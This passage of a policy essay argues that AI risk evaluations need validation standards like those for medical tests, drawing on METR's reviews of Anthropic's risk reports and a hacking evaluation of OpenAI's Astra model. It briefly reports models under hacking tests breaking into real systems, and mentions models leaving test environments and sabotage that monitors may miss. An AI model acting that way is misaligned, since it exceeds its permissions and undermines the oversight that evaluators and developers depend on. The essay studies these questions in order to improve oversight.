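| EU Code of Practice | Qualifications and independence | External validity, by methods the company largely chooses |
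| METR at Anthropic | Expertise and independence, by Anthropic's criteria | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions about risk |
| Transluce and Apollo Research at OpenAI | Conflicts of interest, under OpenAI's rules | Whether tests capture the behavior they target |

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had judged Anthropic's conclusions before METR staff moved into the company's offices. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out a chain of claims about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from more limited misalignment. This structure lets a critic accept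 one claim and reject the next.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. But they believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

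The doubt about detection is the most damaging, because even if Anthropic ran every test correctly, a verdict of "low" is weak evidence if its methods would usually miss a high risk. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 percent chance that the risk is high. If the methods would miss a high risk nine times in ten, a verdict of "low" should reduce the reader's estimate only to about 9 percent. If they would miss it one time in ten, the same verdict should reduce the estimate to about 1 percent.

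METR agreed with the verdict because it judged that the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. More capable models will therefore need a new safety argument.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Under the newer arrangement, Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto publication.

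In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey on how people used the model. In its review, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do the work.

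A reviewer who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its survey procedure might have caught the miscounted answer. But the reviewer had to know what the survey was supposed to prove in order to see that even a correct count would provide little information about the risk.

Outsiders need to be able to check the reviewer's judgment too. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the same day, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for that assessment, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its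 main conclusions and say that redactions had affected the evidence, but readers could not check much of the reasoning.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards. Cotra, who works with METR but wrote in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can tell good evaluators from lenient ones. She also thinks that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, and that evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence. The case for open evidence is strong, as the reanalysis of OvaCheck's data showed, but some AI evidence is harder to release because it could help attackers or competitors. A regulator could let several independent teams read the redacted material, which would at least show whether they agreed.

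### The precedent of medical software

Medical regulators have already extended their standards from laboratory tests to software. In 2017, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national authorities coordinate their rules, issued guidance on clinically evaluating software that works as a medical device. The guidance divides the evidence into a valid clinical association, analytical validation and clinical validation.

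Suppose a company sells a watch program that warns people of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. For a valid clinical association, the company has to show that the pulse pattern the program looks for is linked to the condition. For analytical validation, it has to show that the program correctly detects that pattern in the sensor's signal. For clinical validation, it has to show that the warnings identify the condition well enough in the people who will wear the watch. A program could process every signal correctly and still fail clinical validation if exercise often caused the same pattern.

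These categories closely match the European Union's three kinds of evidence for test kits. For a hacking evaluation, the company would have to show that the skill tested matters in real attacks, that the scores are correct, and that a high score predicts what attackers could do with the released model. The guidance also provides for developers to keep gathering evidence once the software is in use, which suits a product that changes often.

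In *Public Health Impact of Digital Health*, Khoury and Dotson adapted all 44 ACCE questions from genetics to phone apps and wearable devices. Many needed little change. Where an ACCE reviewer would compare results from several laboratories, a reviewer using their version would compare results from several devices. They called it a first attempt and said the approach needed more work.

Both precedents involve products that measure or predict something about a person's health. Regulators can ask whether the watch program detects atrial fibrillation because that is its stated purpose. A general AI model has thousands of uses, so a reviewer first has to choose one.

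### The four ACCE headings applied to a hacking evaluation

In September 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards.

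Before looking at the test results, an ACCE reviewer would define the test's intended use and the threat. Here, the test is used to decide which safeguards the model needs before release. The threat could be a criminal group with ordinary computer skills that uses the public version to break into hospitals and demand ransoms. Assessing the threat from a hostile government with its own expert hackers would require different evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so many reviews would stall at this point.

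| ACCE heading | Evidence needed for the hospital threat | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical validity | Solvable tasks, correct scoring, enough time and tools, a sealed test environment, and similar results from a second team | Audits of some benchmarks and logs, but no common protocol |
| Clinical validity, here the prediction of successful attacks | Such groups break into defended systems more often with models above the cutoff, with the release safeguards switched on | Flaws found in real software and reports of attackers using AI, but little that links a score to a rate of successful attacks |
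| Clinical utility, here the benefit of basing safeguards on the result | Less harm than under another rule, after counting the cost to defenders who lose access | Companies act on test results, but hardly anyone has compared the outcomes |
| Ethical, legal and social implications | Protection for outsiders' systems, fair access for defenders, and rules on publishing dangerous findings | Company policies, redactions and notices to organizations affected by incidents |

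There is decent evidence that models' hacking skills extend to real software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that new models abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 percent. But the cutoff for "Critical" concerns the model's ability, which is only part of the threat. A criminal who has found a flaw in a hospital's software still has to exploit it, avoid detection and collect the money.

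The four incidents at Anthropic are more direct evidence, because models that were taking hacking tests broke into real systems. However, the models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models, so the incidents don't show how far a criminal would get with the public version.

Clinical utility is the hardest to establish. If 1,000 criminals and 100,000 security workers use a model, a filter that stops 90 percent of the criminals and 20 percent of the security workers would stop 900 criminals, but 20,000 security workers would lose help in fixing the flaws that criminals exploit. Whether hospitals would be safer depends on what each group would have done with the model, which a more accurate hacking score would not measure.

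Companies sometimes have to act before they have such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. That is a reasonable use of a weak test when the possible harm is enormous and the safeguards impose little burden. It becomes harder to defend if the safeguards block much legitimate medical research.

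### From a score to an estimate of risk

A risk model makes the missing steps explicit. In a simple one for the hospital threat,

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 groups each make five attempts a year, 4 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $3 million in damage. The expected damage is $120 million a year. If experts who see the new model's scores think it would increase the number of groups to 300 and the success rate to 6 percent, the expected damage rises to $270 million. The company can then say how much harm it expects the model to add, and critics can see which assumption to challenge.

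Researchers have begun to do this with real benchmarks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) showed experts information from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and asked them for probabilities. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps, used estimates from human experts and from AI models playing experts, and ran simulations to combine the uncertainties.

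The results can look more precise than they are. If each of the four factors in the hospital example could be three times too high or too low, and the errors were independent, the total could be wrong by a factor of about nine. If they all went in the same direction, it could be wrong by a factor of 81. Experts can easily share such a bias, as their forecasts for the biology trial showed.

Even so, an explicit model is easier to correct than an expert's overall impression. Investigators may be able to measure the success rate in a trial on a simulated hospital network, and police or insurers may know roughly how many groups are active. Each of these figures can replace a guess in the model, and readers can still see which other inputs are guesses.

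### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Researchers could check predictions of abacavir reactions against past cases, but nobody can do that with a forecast of AI catastrophe. A record without incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems. By the rule of three, 1,000 independent uses without an incident are consistent with a true rate of about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a service with a million similar uses a day would have 3,000 incidents a day. To support a claim of less than one incident per million uses, a company would need about 3 million uses without one. Those uses also have to resemble future ones, and 1,000 requests from friendly testers are poor evidence of what a criminal will try.

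Evaluators can instead count intermediate outcomes, events that would have to come before a catastrophe and are common enough to measure. They could record how often a model leaves its test environment without permission, or plant examples of sabotage and count how many the company's monitors catch. Cancer researchers similarly count late-stage diagnoses while they wait for data on deaths. These substitutes can mislead in both fields. For example, an AI company might eliminate careless rule-breaking, which is easy to count, but not a rarer and more deliberate kind.

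Models also change faster than researchers can study them, so the results of a trial like the one in biology soon describe outdated models. Medical companies face a milder version of this problem. GRAIL, for example, could check its new version of Galleri on stored blood. An AI evaluator can rerun old tasks on a new model, but that does not show whether the new model's score is linked to real harm in the same way as the old model's.

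One response is to assess a company over a set period instead of a single model at its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did this for AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such a review can cover unreleased models and the safeguards around them, but its findings will also go out of date. A regulator could give each validation an expiry date and require revalidation sooner if the model, its tools or its safeguards changed substantially.

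Attackers and safeguards also change in response to each other. A criminal who meets a new filter will look for a way around it, whereas a person's genes do not change in response to a genetic test. The closest medical parallel is a virus, which can mutate so that an existing test misses it. Health agencies watch for new variants and revise the tests. AI evaluators would need people who keep attacking the safeguards after release, and a way to learn what real attackers are doing.

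Harm also depends on who has access to the model. If a chatbot has 50 million users and one in 100,000 wants to break into companies, there are 500 potential attackers. If the developer offers the same model only to 2,000 vetted security teams and one in 1,000 misuses it, two teams misuse it. The model's hacking score is the same in both cases. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy and try to remove the safeguards. An evaluation validated for one form of release therefore needs new evidence for another, just as a laboratory test does when doctors use it on different patients.

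Controlling access can help researchers gather this evidence. The Singapore Consensus lists among its priorities trials of mental-health effects that expand access in stages, as clinical trials do. A company could apply the same method to hacking, giving access first to vetted organizations and then to larger groups, and stopping if incidents exceeded a preset limit. This would reveal common problems before everyone was exposed to them, but it would reveal little about what criminals would do, because the company would try to keep them out of the early groups.

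Trials with people can partly fill that gap. Researchers could randomly assign participants with ordinary computer skills to attack a simulated hospital network with or without the model, then test whether the benchmark score predicted the difference between the two groups. Participants would need enough time and training to represent a determined criminal, and a trial could miss what a rare expert could do.

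Incident reports can record what real criminals do with AI, and the Singapore Consensus also calls for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. The number of reports would not give a rate, for the same reason that eight known false positives did not give the error rate of Lyme tests. Investigators would also need to know how many people used the model and how many incidents went unnoticed. A regulator could make the reports more useful by requiring companies to state, before releasing a model, how often they expect each kind of incident and how they will count it. Outside evaluators could then compare those forecasts with what happened.
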